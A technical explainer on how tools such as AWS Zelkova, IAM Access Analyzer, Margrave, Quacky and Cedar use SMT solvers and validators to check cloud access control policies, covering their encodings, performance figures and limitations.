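Zelkova needs no separate language for properties, because a property can itself be a policy. A property that limits what a policy may allow is an upper bound, and the policy must be less permissive than the bound or equivalent to it. A lower bound specifies what a policy must allow, so the policy must be equivalent or more permissive. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat detection service, uses Zelkova with a lower bound to check that a new customer's policy gives GuardDuty the permissions it needs.

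Suppose the university's administrator wants people to read course files only from the university's private network. The upper bound has two rules:

- Allow everyone to read any file if the request comes from that network.
- Allow everyone to do anything other than read files, from anywhere.

Nobody ever puts this policy into force, so the second rule is not as alarming as it looks. It makes the check ignore actions the property isn't about. Without it, any policy that let a lecturer upload a file would exceed the bound.

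Policy Y fails the check because it allows strangers to read files from anywhere. Policy X fails too, since it lets students read the exam at home. Adding the network condition to Y's allow rule makes the policy pass, but students on campus can still read the class roster. The proof is correct, but it covers only the property the administrator wrote down.

AWS also offers ready-made properties, such as whether anyone in the world can access a bucket or a queue, for customers who don't want to write their own. AWS describes the check for public buckets as a comparison with a special policy. AWS's security team scans the company's internal accounts with such checks. The scanner opens a ticket for the owner of a faulty policy and closes it once the owner fixes the policy.

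"Public" needs an exact definition too, and AWS has had to revise its own. The original check ignored access for trusted parties, such as specific accounts, and counted any remaining access as public. This worked badly for internet addresses, because one company can own millions of them. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a policy as public if, apart from trusted parties, it allows requests from more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses.

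SMT solvers are not designed to count solutions, so the check groups addresses that the policy treats alike into classes. The solver tests one address from each class, and the check adds up the sizes of the classes that the policy allows. In one example, Alice may connect from one block of 2²⁵ addresses and Bob from another, but a deny rule covers half of Alice's block. That leaves 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ = 50,331,648 allowed addresses, so the policy is public. In a test on real policies, each policy had only 1.1 classes on average.

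Other properties concern a series of requests, but comparing two policies covers only one request at a time. For example, one role may be able to take on a second role that can change the first role's permissions. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues) describes how AWS looks for such chains before it launches a service. Zelkova determines whether one resource can reach another, and a second program searches the resulting network of connections. The system can analyze more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. Engineers who received its findings marked fewer than 7% as "Not-Useful", but this rate does not measure how many risks the system missed.

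Information flow is even harder to check, because a reader the policy permits can pass data to someone it would refuse. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that verified information-flow properties of cloud policies for connected devices.

### Wildcards as constraints on strings

The solver also needs an exact translation of each wildcard. Zelkova translates simple patterns into tests of whether a string begins with, ends with or contains some text. The pattern `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "begins with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`".

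Zelkova translates the pattern `ab*bc` as "begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`", plus a constraint that excludes the string `abc`. That string meets both conditions by using its `b` twice, but the pattern does not match it.

The three tests are not enough for patterns with `?` or with more than two asterisks. For `a*b*c*d`, they would accept `acbd` because it begins with `a`, ends with `d` and contains `b` and `c`, even though `b` and `c` are in the wrong order. Zelkova translates these patterns into regular expressions that have to match the whole string.

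General solvers sometimes have trouble with regular expressions. When Backes and colleagues wrote their paper, neither Microsoft's solver Z3 nor the academic solver CVC4 could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where `*` stands for any sequence of characters. A person can see that none does, because the first pattern requires an `a` and at least four `b`s, while the second requires only an `a` and three.

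AWS therefore extended Z3 to convert each regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The string matches if the machine ends in an accepting state. Automata can be combined, so the extension can build one that accepts exactly the strings that match the first pattern but not the second. If this automaton has no path from its starting state to an accepting state, no such string exists.

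Zelkova runs its solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. On two million randomly chosen checks, the ordinary version of Z3 was fastest about 96% of the time. The automata version was fastest on only 525 checks, and a matching request existed in all of them. But on many of those 525, the other solvers never finished.

Zelkova represents an internet address as bits, so a rule for a range of addresses becomes a test of the first few bits. If a policy compares a field only in ways that ignore case, Zelkova converts the text to lowercase. If the policy also compares the field exactly, Zelkova instead writes a regular expression that accepts each letter in either case.

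### Speed and scale

Checking a policy that can contain the wildcards `*` and `?` is PSPACE-complete in general. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, and no known method solves every case quickly. Real policies are mostly much easier than the worst case. In 2018, Backes and colleagues measured Zelkova on one million randomly selected questions, and it answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

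Zelkova returned "unknown" if its solvers ran out of time or it could not handle something in the policy. A program that gets this result has to fail open or closed, as it would if an XACML engine returned Indeterminate. For public access, AWS fails closed and treats a bucket as public if the check times out. This can lock out legitimate users even though nobody has changed the policy, for example if an update makes a solver too slow on that policy's formula.

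By 2022, AWS's policy analysis was generating a billion solver queries a day. The set of solvers has also changed, and now consists of Z3, CVC4, its successor cvc5, and NFA2SAT, a newer string solver. AWS kept CVC4 because cvc5 was better on many queries but slower on others.

D'Antoni and colleagues tested their address check on 700,000 policies, with a limit of three seconds for each. The method that timed out less often did so on seven policies, and it took three milliseconds or less on half of all the policies. These results come from AWS's own policies and computers, and they don't include the time someone needs to write a property or decide what to do about a violation.

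The same method works for other policy languages. *CloudSec* (2023) describes a framework that, like Zelkova, translates policies into formulas for SMT solvers, but lets users define the policy language. The paper also discusses "performance cliffs", where a solver suddenly becomes much slower.

### The printed formula and negated operators

A proof about a formula applies to the policy only if the formula is true for exactly the requests the engine allows. Step 1 of the encoding, as Backes and colleagues print it, does not always meet this requirement.

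One rule from the community workshop requires that a member's status be neither "suspended" nor "expired". On AWS, the author would use `StringNotEquals` with both values. The printed formula gives (status exists) ∧ (status ≠ "suspended" ∨ status ≠ "expired"), which differs from AWS's documentation in two ways.

According to AWS, a negated operator is true when the field is missing, but the formula is false in that case. The formula also joins its two comparisons with "or", so it is true for any status that is present, even "suspended" or "expired", because every status differs from at least one of those values. AWS's *Conditions with multiple context keys or values* explains that a negated condition is true only if none of the listed values match.

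| Member's status | Printed formula | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| active | true | true |
| suspended | true | false |
| missing | false | true |

The consequences depend on whether the rule allows or denies access. In an allow rule, the formula would leave out members with no status, whom the engine lets in, so a proof that only members with a recorded status can book a machine would be wrong. In a deny rule, the same difference would cause a false alarm, because the engine refuses members whom the formula lets through. For suspended members, these consequences are reversed.

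Negating the whole positive condition corrects both differences: ¬((status exists) ∧ (status = "suspended" ∨ status = "expired")).

The printed equation is therefore a simplification, and Zelkova probably does not use it for every operator. Backes and colleagues write that their implementation supports the complete list of operators, and they give different formulas for `IfExists` and `ForAllValues`. The later formalization by D'Antoni and colleagues avoids the problem by giving a missing field the special value "null" and defining how each comparison treats that value. But a developer who built a checker from the 2018 equation alone would get wrong answers about negated conditions.

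### Several policies at once

Zelkova's formula covers one policy, but AWS often uses several to decide a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why the answers for each policy can't simply be combined.

In the paper's example, a role called Ace belongs to account 111 and tries to read a file in the bucket Photo, which belongs to account 222. Both accounts must allow the access. If the bucket's policy names account 111 as a whole, a policy attached to the role can grant Ace that access.

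| Case | Policy attached to Ace | Policy attached to the bucket | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | allows account 111 | refuse |
| B | allows reading from Photo | none | refuse |
| C | allows reading from Photo | allows account 111 | allow |

Requiring each policy to allow the request is not enough in case C, where the formula for the bucket's policy contains *p* = "111" but the principal in the request is "111/Ace". Zelkova would report that the bucket's policy does not allow the request, so the combined answer would be a refusal.

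The researchers' tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, evaluates the bucket's policy twice, with a different principal each time. Let *R* be the formula for the role's policy and *B*(*p*) the formula for the bucket's policy with principal *p*. If no deny rule applies, the engine allows the request when

*R* ∧ (*B*("111/Ace") ∨ *B*("111"))

is true. In case C, *R* and *B*("111") are true, so the answer is now correct.

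To test whether the full model matches the engine, the researchers compared three programs: the model, the Java code that AWS runs, and a program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. They generated about 1,500 cases from the different types of policy and the ways each one could allow or deny a request.

The model and the engine agreed in every case. The program based on the documentation differed from both in two edge cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One case combined a deny rule for everyone except a listed principal with a separate limit on a user's permissions. AWS now warns customers against this combination. So even a careful author who had read the documentation could have misjudged what the engine would do.

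The test covers how the engine combines policies. The researchers deliberately left out the many ways to write an individual policy. For those they rely on Zelkova, which by then had been in production for more than seven years. People outside AWS can't repeat the comparison because the engine's code is not public.

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer handles about two million requests a week, and it answered 99% of a sample of one million requests within 349 milliseconds. One Amazon team uses it to find everyone who can reach sensitive customer data. Another uses it to check whether proposed changes to organization-wide limits would allow access they shouldn't or remove access they should keep, and a third uses it to check whether other policies will block an automated setup before it starts.

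The team that looks after sensitive data already had its own method of combining several policies for Zelkova. On 3,819 of the team's requests, the new method gave the same answers as the old one and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The team switched to it anyway, partly because the researchers had tested the new model against the engine.

### A fault that a check of the policy text would miss

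A correct model of how the engine is supposed to work can also give the wrong answer if the running system has a fault. Stedi's *We discovered an AWS access vulnerability* (2024) describes such a case from June 2023, when the company's developers were testing rules that compared a label on a user with a label on a role. Test users kept getting more access than the rules allowed because, in certain policies, AWS treated the comparison as true even when the labels differed.

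This happened because AWS supplied incorrect label values to the logic that evaluated the rules. AWS corrected this for new roles in October 2023 and for existing ones in January 2024, and it notified affected customers. Stedi had found the problem before releasing its product.

A formula built from the policy's text would have contained the comparison as its author wrote it, so a solver would have found nothing wrong. Stedi's developers found the fault with ordinary tests on the running system. They had spent a long time looking for their own mistake, partly because they knew that AWS used automated reasoning to check its access controls. AWS was also skeptical at first, suggesting that the conditions were wrong.

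The correctness of an "unsatisfiable" result also depends on the correctness of the solver. When a solver finds a request that satisfies the formula, anyone can check that request against the formula. An "unsatisfiable" result leaves nothing to check unless the solver also produces a proof that another program can verify.

### Whether the proof is worth the effort

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that automated reasoning and formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik had helped build a simplified checker based on the 2018 paper because some customers could not use Zelkova directly. Kaushik also said that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that comparing permissiveness makes broad specifications hard to write. The upper bound for the university's network,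 for example, needs a rule that allows everything the property is not about. Kaushik nevertheless encouraged people to adopt such tools, especially for checking policies before they take effect.

Later figures from AWS partly support the objection. D'Antoni and colleagues classify 71.5% of their 700,000 checks as "trivial", and a simplification step left only 225,215 policies for their new analysis, so most of the checks did not need a powerful solver. But the simplification step relies on the exact meaning of the rules, so the figures don't show that a search for suspicious text would have been enough. They also cover only one property, public access, and only policies that contain internet addresses.

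Stedi wanted proof that none of its employees could read the sensitive data its customers store with it, including health insurance records. Its staff already reviewed every change to the policies, but a review could not rule out mistakes. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe the checker they built with Z3.

The checker tests whether a role has all the permissions in a given set, such as reading and writing files, and whether it has none of them.

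| Has all of them | Has none of them | Class |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | allowed |
| no | yes | prohibited |
| no | no | inconclusive |
| yes | yes | inconclusive |

The last row occurs when the set of permissions is empty, although it looks impossible. It is vacuously true, just as `ForAllValues` is for a missing field.

In one test, Jeon and colleagues looked for roles, other than the customers' own, that could read and write any file. They expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones. The checker found the three, but also an inconclusive role that could read any file and write none. "Inconclusive" is misleading here, because the solver had fully determined whether the role could read and whether it could write. Separate tests for reading and writing would have classed the role as "allowed" for reading, which matters more to a company worried about employees seeing customer data.

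Jeon and colleagues write that the inconclusive class led to the most improvements in their policies, but they do not count the changes. The company reports greater confidence that its controls work as intended, though it published this account for customers and had an interest in a good result. The unexpected role is also weak evidence against Kaushik's objection. Its permission to read everything contained a wildcard that a text search could probably have found, although such a search could not have supported the claim that no other role had the same access.

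Stedi's checker ignored conditions in rules, as well as policies attached to resources. If a checker ignores a condition in an allow rule, it overestimates access, which can only cause false alarms. If it ignores one in a deny rule, the rule appears to block more than it does, and the checker can miss an unintended allow. Stedi's checker also did not report which part of a role's policies caused an inconclusive result, so staff had to find it by trial and error.

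It was also less predictable than Zelkova. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half of the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds. The developers encountered other checks that took a minute or more. Wildcards slowed it down the most. Stedi expected no more than four wildcards in any of its own checks, so the program might not be practical for a company with more complicated policies.

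## Finding unintended access when nobody has written down the intent

Zelkova can check a policy only against a property that somebody has written down, and most AWS customers do not write one. In *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, Backes, Berrueco and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the considerable technical skill needed to work out which criteria matter, express them as a query and interpret the result. The check returns only a yes or a no, and a no can mean that either the policy or the property is wrong.

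Developers have therefore built tools that don't require a written property to check. Some check for access that hardly anyone wants, using a definition built into the tool. Others summarize a policy, list the effects of an edit or measure how much the policy permits, and a person then decides whether the output matches what the author meant.

### A built-in definition of public access

Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, has a feature called Block Public Access that can reject any policy that would make a bucket public. According to AWS's *ACCT.08*, it is on by default for buckets created since April 28, 2023. Customers who want a public bucket, for example to host a website, can turn it off.

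The feature uses a customer's policy to infer whom they trust, rather than asking them. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* illustrates the idea with names. A policy that admits everyone named Andrew is public, because nobody controls who has that name. A policy that admits every Andrew in account 111122223333 is not public, because the account's owner controls who can use it. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea as "trust safety".

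AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* defines a bucket policy as public unless it grants access only to fixed values of at least one listed field, such as the principal, organization, account, source network or IP address. A fixed value contains no wildcard and no variable that the engine fills in for each request.

| Who has access | Public? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in organization `o-12345678` | no | one party controls the organization, even if it has hundreds of thousands of users |
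| Everyone on a network whose ID matches `vpc-*` | yes | the pattern matches other customers' networks |
| Everyone on network `vpc-91237329` | no | the value is fixed |
| Users named Alice in a finance department who belong to any organization, use two-factor login and a secure connection, and have the private address 10.20.30.40 | yes | a stranger can arrange all of this |
| Everyone, but a deny rule covers all requests from outside `o-12345678` | no | the deny rule removes the excess |

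The Alice policy has six restrictions, but a stranger could create a user called Alice in their own account and satisfy all of them. The last row needs a logic solver because the answer depends on how the two rules interact.

Internet addresses did not fit the original scheme. A company can own a range of 2²⁴ addresses, so a policy that admits one such range may be reasonable. But a policy could list many ranges, and 256 of that size would cover every IPv4 address. AWS therefore had to count addresses, and it chose the limit of 2²⁴ after talking to customers.

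One of its solvers, NFA2SAT, cannot do arithmetic, so D'Antoni and colleagues also found a way to enforce the limit without adding anything up. A program works out in advance which combinations of address classes exceed it. In the earlier example, Alice's block consists of two classes with 2²⁴ addresses each, and a deny rule covers one of them. Bob's block is a single class of 2²⁵. The policy exceeds the limit if it allows both halves of Alice's block or all of Bob's, so the solver only has to test

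(Alice's first half ∧ Alice's second half) ∨ Bob's block.

Bob's block alone makes this true. In the tests, this version also timed out on only seven policies, compared with 13 for the version with addition.

AWS's user guide describes the limit differently. It classes a policy as public if a range is broader than `/8` (a block of 2²⁴ addresses), and does not mention adding ranges together. A policy author who lists two separate `/8` blocks could conclude from the guide that the policy is not public, but the paper's method classes it as public.

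Block Public Access can also block access that the bucket's owner meant to allow. In one AWS example, a bucket policy has three rules that give access to an AWS logging service, to a second account and to everyone. If the owner turns on the setting that restricts public buckets, the second account loses access too, because S3 treats the whole policy as public. Removing the rule that gives access to everyone restores the second account's access.

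The definition does not cover access that is too broad but not public. A policy that names the wrong account passes, because somebody controls that account as well. A policy that lets an entire organization read the salary files also passes.

### A summary of who has access

To find errors of this kind, Backes and colleagues asked "who has access?" instead of "is this policy correct?". They answer it with a list of statements called findings. Together, the findings should cover every request the policy allows, describe that access as narrowly as possible and be few enough for a person to read. In December 2019, AWS released IAM Access Analyzer, a service that produces these findings.

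The researchers' example is a policy with three rules about the network a request comes from and the organization that makes it:

- Allow requests from network `vpc-a` or `vpc-b`.
- Allow requests from organization `o-2`.
- Deny requests from `vpc-b` unless the organization is `o-1`.

| Network | `o-1` | `o-2` | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vpc-a` | allow | allow | allow |
| `vpc-b` | allow | refuse | refuse |
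| Any other network | refuse | allow | refuse |

A program could test all nine combinations and report the five that the policy allows. That list would be longer than necessary, because the organization makes no difference on `vpc-a`. The researchers' method, stratified predicate abstraction, starts with the broadest description and narrows it only where it has to:

1. The program collects the values that the policy mentions, here two networks and two organizations.
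2. It starts with "anyone" and asks Zelkova whether the policy allows a request that no narrower description covers. Such a request would come from neither network and neither organization. The policy refuses it, so "anyone" is too broad.
3. The program fixes one field at a time, which gives four descriptions, and tests each in the same way. The policy allows requests from `vpc-a` by organizations it does not mention, so "the network is `vpc-a`" becomes a finding. "The organization is `o-2`" becomes another, because `o-2` has access from networks the policy does not mention. The other two descriptions are too broad.
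4. The program narrows those two further and skips any combination that a finding already covers. Only "`vpc-b` and `o-1`" remains. The policy allows it, so it becomes the third finding.

This takes six questions instead of nine, and the reduction is larger when a policy uses more fields. The researchers prove that the findings cover every request the policy allows and that no finding is redundant.

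However, the findings can overstate access. "The organization is `o-2`" includes requests that `o-2` makes from `vpc-b`, which the policy denies. The paper first presents the three findings as the exact conditions for access, then acknowledges the overstatement in a footnote. An exact finding would need an exception, which would make it harder to judge. Because the findings cover everything the policy allows, a reviewer who accepts them all has accepted all of that access. But a reviewer who objects to a finding may be objecting to access that nobody has. The list omits unintended denies, so the reviewer has to notice that someone is missing from it.

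The findings also use only values from the policy itself. This works well when the author understands each rule but not how the rules combine. It probably helps less when the author misreads a pattern. Someone who thinks `repo:example-bakery*` covers only their own organization would probably misread a finding that contains it in the same way.

Access Analyzer monitors the policies in a customer's account and repeats its analysis whenever one changes. In the original design, the customer's account or organization is a zone of trust, and the service reports only access from outside it. If the housing association kept its minutes on AWS and its staff were users in its own account, the service as originally designed would not report that staff could read the pay committee's minutes.

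Customers can archive a finding if they intended the access. Otherwise, they can follow a link to edit the policy, and the service marks the finding as resolved once the access is gone. Gacek (2020), in *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, calls this "pay-as-you-go specification". The archived findings gradually become a partial record of *I*, the requests the author means to allow.

To evaluate the method, Backes and colleagues took a random sample of 1,387 policies in use. They set aside 1,222 that had fewer than ten possible findings each, since lists that short are easy to review. The other 165 had a median length of 91 lines. The program took less than 0.43 seconds per finding for all but one of these policies, which took 2.3 seconds per finding. It produced at most half the possible number of findings for 85% of the 165 policies, and at most a fifth for 64%.

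It is hard to judge from these ratios how many findings a customer would have to read, because a fifth of the possible findings could be ten out of 50 or 1,000 out of 5,000.

A language model could also write the summary. *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (2025) investigates this use. Such a summary may be easier to read, but it isn't guaranteed to include every request the policy allows unless another program checks it.

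### Comparing two versions of a policy

*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes access control as a continuous process, because systems and the rules about their data keep changing. Someone who has just edited a policy may find it easier to judge what the edit changed than to judge the whole policy.

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, imagine a company that discovers sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy, and the information disappears from the page. But nobody knows what else the edit changed. The researchers' tool, Margrave, answers this for policies in a subset of XACML:

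1. It turns every attribute value in the policies into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the requester is a student or the action is "assign".
2. It represents each policy as a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart made of these questions. Each path ends in permit, deny, "not applicable" or a mark for combinations that the author has declared impossible.
3. It follows both diagrams at once and records the pair of results at the end of each path. With four possible results per policy, there are 16 possible pairs.
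4. It lists the requests for which the two results differ.

In the paper's example, a university lets faculty view and assign both internal grades and external grades, the ones students receive. The university then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades. A careless author gives them the same permissions as faculty. Margrave lists eight requests that change from "not applicable" to permit:

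| New permission | Teaching assistant | Teaching assistant who is also a student |
|---|---|---|
| View internal grades | intended | intended |
| Assign internal grades | intended | intended |
| View external grades | unintended | unintended |
| Assign external grades | unintended | unintended |

Half the list is about external grades, which the edit was not supposed to affect. After the author corrects the policy, the list contains only internal grades.

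The next error is harder to spot. The university lets relatives of faculty take courses and receive grades, and some of the new permissions apply to people who are faculty themselves. A reader of the list has to realize that two professors can be married to each other, so one person could both assign and receive external grades. Fisler and colleagues write that the output would "hopefully" lead someone to think of this.

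A comparison also leaves out errors that both versions share. If teaching assistants already had access to external grades before the edit, that access would not appear in the list.

Margrave compared policies fast enough to be used after every edit. It took two milliseconds on a policy with 50 yes-or-no questions from a working conference management system. But it did not support complex conditions. In AWS policies, which match patterns against text, one edit can change the result for more requests than any program could list. Backes and colleagues say this led them to use summaries instead.

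Current tools mostly report whether a change makes a policy more or less permissive. Zelkova does this by comparing two policies, and Cedar has a similar tool. The Amazon tool for checking changes to organization-wide limits, which Barnett and colleagues describe, goes further. But it requires somebody to write down part of the intent, namely which access should never exist and which permissions applications need.

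### Measuring how much a policy permits

When an edit is supposed to add permissions, the new version is expected to be more permissive, so it is more useful to measure by how much. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) presents Quacky, a tool that measures this. Like Zelkova, Quacky translates a policy into a formula, but it uses a solver that counts the solutions up to a maximum text length.

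One of the researchers' examples is a simplified model of the permissions involved in a data breach at the bank Capital One, where a role had broad access to S3 buckets. If names can have up to 20 characters, each a letter, a digit or one of four symbols, there are 66 possible characters and 66 + 66² + … + 66²⁰ possible names. If the role may read only `firewall/*`, the first nine characters are fixed and up to eleven are free, which leaves 1 + 66 + … + 66¹¹ names.

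| Files the role may read | Possible names |
|---|---|
| any file | about 2.50 × 10³⁶ |
| `firewall/*` | about 1.05 × 10²⁰ |
| two named files | 2 |

These are possible names, not existing files. If the `firewall` bucket holds 300 files, the second rule exposes 300. Quacky can limit its count to real resources if the user supplies a list of them.

The measure can also point to the wrong part of a change. In December 2021, AWS expanded a policy for its own automated support systems and accidentally included `s3:GetObject`, the action for reading files. A bot that tracks such changes published the new version on GitHub, several users objected, and AWS removed the action. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests that simplified versions of the policy allow:

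| Version | Actions | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| Expanded, with file reading | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

The researchers write that file reading increased permissiveness by "almost an order of magnitude", but by their own counts the increase is about 25%. The additions that AWS kept multiplied the count by about 4 × 10⁶⁶. A reviewer who relied on these counts would have worried about those additions and not much about the mistake. The count does distinguish file reading from some other actions, because the total would still have been 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ if AWS had removed `s3:DescribeJob` instead.

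A count is more useful when the policy's author knows what it should be. A policy from an AWS help forum was supposed to limit a bucket to certain users, but Quacky counted 8.39 × 10¹⁰ allowed user IDs. Removing one line that ended in a wildcard reduced the count to two. An author who expected two people would notice the difference. But the wildcard stood for the session name of a single role, so Quacky was counting possible session names, and the large number could be a false alarm.

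Quacky may also be too slow for routine checks. D'Antoni and colleagues report that it averages more than 100 seconds on simple policies, while the public access check has a limit of three seconds.

The same group later used counts to tighten policies automatically. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) describes a program that reduces a policy's permissiveness to a given bound. The user must also supply a set of requests that the policy has to keep allowing, and any legitimate request missing from that set could become an unintended deny.

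### Whether people notice the errors

The papers on these tools contain little evidence that rule authors recognize errors in the output. Backes and colleagues measured the size of the summaries and the speed of the program. Fisler and colleagues expected that "a vigilant user would immediately notice" the mistake about external grades, but did not test this with users. Margrave printed each request whose decision had changed as a row of ones and zeros, which the researchers considered unsuitable for end users without a better interface.

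People caught a real error in the AWS support policy by looking at a change to it. But they knew AWS well and had inspected the new text by hand, so their success is weak evidence of how well an ordinary author would do with a list of findings.

Research on other systems offers some indirect evidence. In the study by Madejski and colleagues, Facebook users recognized mistakes when they saw the posts concerned, though a post is much more concrete than a statement about networks and organizations. In the Windows experiment by Reeder and colleagues, students who could see the resulting permissions in a grid did somewhat better than students who used the ordinary screens with the same conflict scheme, but still failed in most of their attempts.

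Readers can also overlook small differences in a value. The sample policy in Gacek's slides has an eleven-digit account number, 11112222333, but AWS account numbers have twelve digits. The sample finding for that policy shows a twelve-digit number. An author who mistypes an account number could just as easily miss the mistake in a real finding.

The number of findings and the share of false alarms affect how carefully people read the findings. Engineers dismissed few of the findings from the internal AWS system that Xu, Guo and colleagues describe. Backes and colleagues don't report how many findings a typical Access Analyzer customer receives or how many of those findings customers archive. The archived share would be hard to interpret anyway, because a customer can archive a finding without looking into it.

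## Policy languages and engines built to leave less room for error

Zelkova, Access Analyzer and Quacky analyze policy languages that existed before them, so their developers had to handle whatever authors could write in those languages, including patterns with many asterisks and operators that are true when a field is missing. When AWS designed Cedar, it left features out so that authors would have fewer ways to make a mistake and a solver could analyze any rule.

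In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) aim for a policy language that is expressive, fast, safe and analyzable. Expressiveness conflicts with the other goals, because a very expressive language may contain constructs that run slowly or that no tool can analyze exactly.

### One shape for every rule

Every Cedar rule starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. Next comes the scope, which limits the principal, the action and the resource, and then any further conditions. The housing association could write its rule for staff like this:

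```
permit (
  principal in Group::"staff",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"general-meetings"
);
```

Cedar treats users, groups, files and folders as entities, each with a type and an ID, and `in` tests whether one entity belongs to another. This rule ignores file names. It covers `agm-minutes` if that file is in the folder, and the pay committee's minutes only if somebody files them there. The author no longer has to predict what a pattern will match, but a misfiled document now causes the same kind of error. `in` also includes subfolders at every level, so the rule would cover a confidential subfolder that a colleague adds next year.

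Cedar's only operator for matching text patterns is `like`, which uses `*` as a wildcard. AWS lists the lack of regular expressions as an inherent limitation of the language. This lack prevents errors caused by missing anchors and differences between regex dialects, but an author can still write `example-bakery*` instead of `example-bakery/*` and match other names that start with `example-bakery`.

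Like AWS's older policy language, Cedar denies access by default and lets forbid rules override permit rules, whatever their order. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* adds that no rule can change the application's data. A reader can therefore work out what each rule does on its own. But exceptions take more care. For example, a permit rule for Jana, the teaching assistant in the Windows experiment, could not override a forbid rule for one of Jana's groups. The author would have to write the exception into the forbid rule with the keyword `unless`.

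### What the validator catches

Suppose the community workshop already has a rule that lets all members book machines, and the author wants to exclude suspended members:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"book", resource)
when { principal.staus == "suspended" };
```

The author has misspelled "status". Without a check, this rule would cause an error on every booking, so Cedar would skip it and suspended members could keep booking.

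Cedar's validator checks rules against a schema before they take effect. The schema declares the entity types, their attributes, and the principals and resources each action can involve. The workshop's schema declares the members' attribute as `status?: String`, where the question mark makes it optional. The validator rejects the rule because members have no attribute called `staus`.

After the author corrects the spelling, the validator rejects the rule again because the rule reads an optional attribute without first testing whether it exists. The table shows four versions of the condition, and the last two columns give the decision Cedar would reach if it ran each version as written.

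| Condition of the forbid rule | Validator | Suspended member | Member with no status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `when { principal.staus == "suspended" }` | rejects | allow | allow |
| `when { principal.status == "suspended" }` | rejects | refuse | allow |
| `when { principal has status && principal.status == "suspended" }` | accepts | refuse | allow |
| `unless { principal has status && principal.status == "active" }` | accepts | refuse | refuse |

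The third version adds the test that Cedar's documentation recommends. This avoids the error but gives the same decisions as the second version, so an author who stops there still lets in every member with no status. The fourth version keeps those members out. The validator accepts both the third and fourth versions because neither can cause a type error, and it has no information about which one the workshop wants.

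The validator checks a rule against each action in the schema, using the principal and resource types that the action allows. As it reads, it tracks which optional attributes must exist at each point in the rule. After `principal has status &&`, it treats `principal.status` as safe. It would reject the rule if the two sides of `&&` were swapped.

Cedar's validator also ignores parts of a rule that Cedar can never evaluate. Cutler and colleagues give the example of TinyTodo, a shared task list application. One rule lets people see a list if they are among `resource.readers`. When somebody creates a list, the resource is the application itself, which has no `readers`. But the rule does not apply to that action, so reporting an error would be a false alarm. The same reasoning lets the validator warn about a rule whose condition is always false or always true.

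Cedar's validator accepts the misspelled value in `principal.status == "suspnded"` because the schema allows any text as a status. A rule that passes validation can still fail at run time if the data does not fit the schema, the rule refers to an entity missing from the data, or a calculation produces too large a number. Validation is also optional, since Cedar evaluates even rules that fail it.

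### Questions a solver can answer about Cedar rules

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit that translates Cedar rules into formulas for an SMT solver. Like Zelkova, it can compare how permissive two sets of rules are.

In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application has one long rule that lets people view and comment on their own files and on anyone's PNG or JPEG files that are not private. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: permit owners, permit access to PNG and JPEG files, and forbid access to private files.

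| Request | Original rule | Three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Owner views own public photo | allow | allow |
| Owner views own private photo | allow | refuse |
| Another user views a public photo | allow | allow |
| Another user views a private photo | refuse | refuse |

The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because the forbid rule also applies to owners. The developer removes the forbid rule and adds `unless { resource.private }` to the rule about image files. The tool then reports that the two sets are equivalent.

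Cedar's analysis can also return an example of a request that two versions of the rules treat differently. Cutler and colleagues describe a faulty edit to TinyTodo's rules that was meant to leave all permissions unchanged. Their analysis finds a request that the old rules allow and the new ones refuse, in which an intern called Aaron asks for the lists he owns.

The toolkit can also examine a single set of rules for likely mistakes:

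| Finding | What it means |
|---|---|
| Shadowed permit | another permit rule already allows everything this one allows |
| Impossible condition | a permit rule's conditions contradict each other, so it never applies |
| Forbid override | a forbid rule blocks everything a permit rule allows |
| Complete denial | the rules refuse every request of a certain kind |

Nobody has to write down a property for these checks, because authors seldom want a rule that does nothing. Most of the findings point to missing access, but a shadowed permit can also be a clue to overly broad access. If a rule that lets the treasurer read the pay committee's minutes is redundant, some other rule already gives that access to the treasurer, and perhaps to other people too.

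In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) applied a demonstration tool to eight example applications and found potential mistakes by the rules' authors in three of them. Each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve.

### Soundness and completeness

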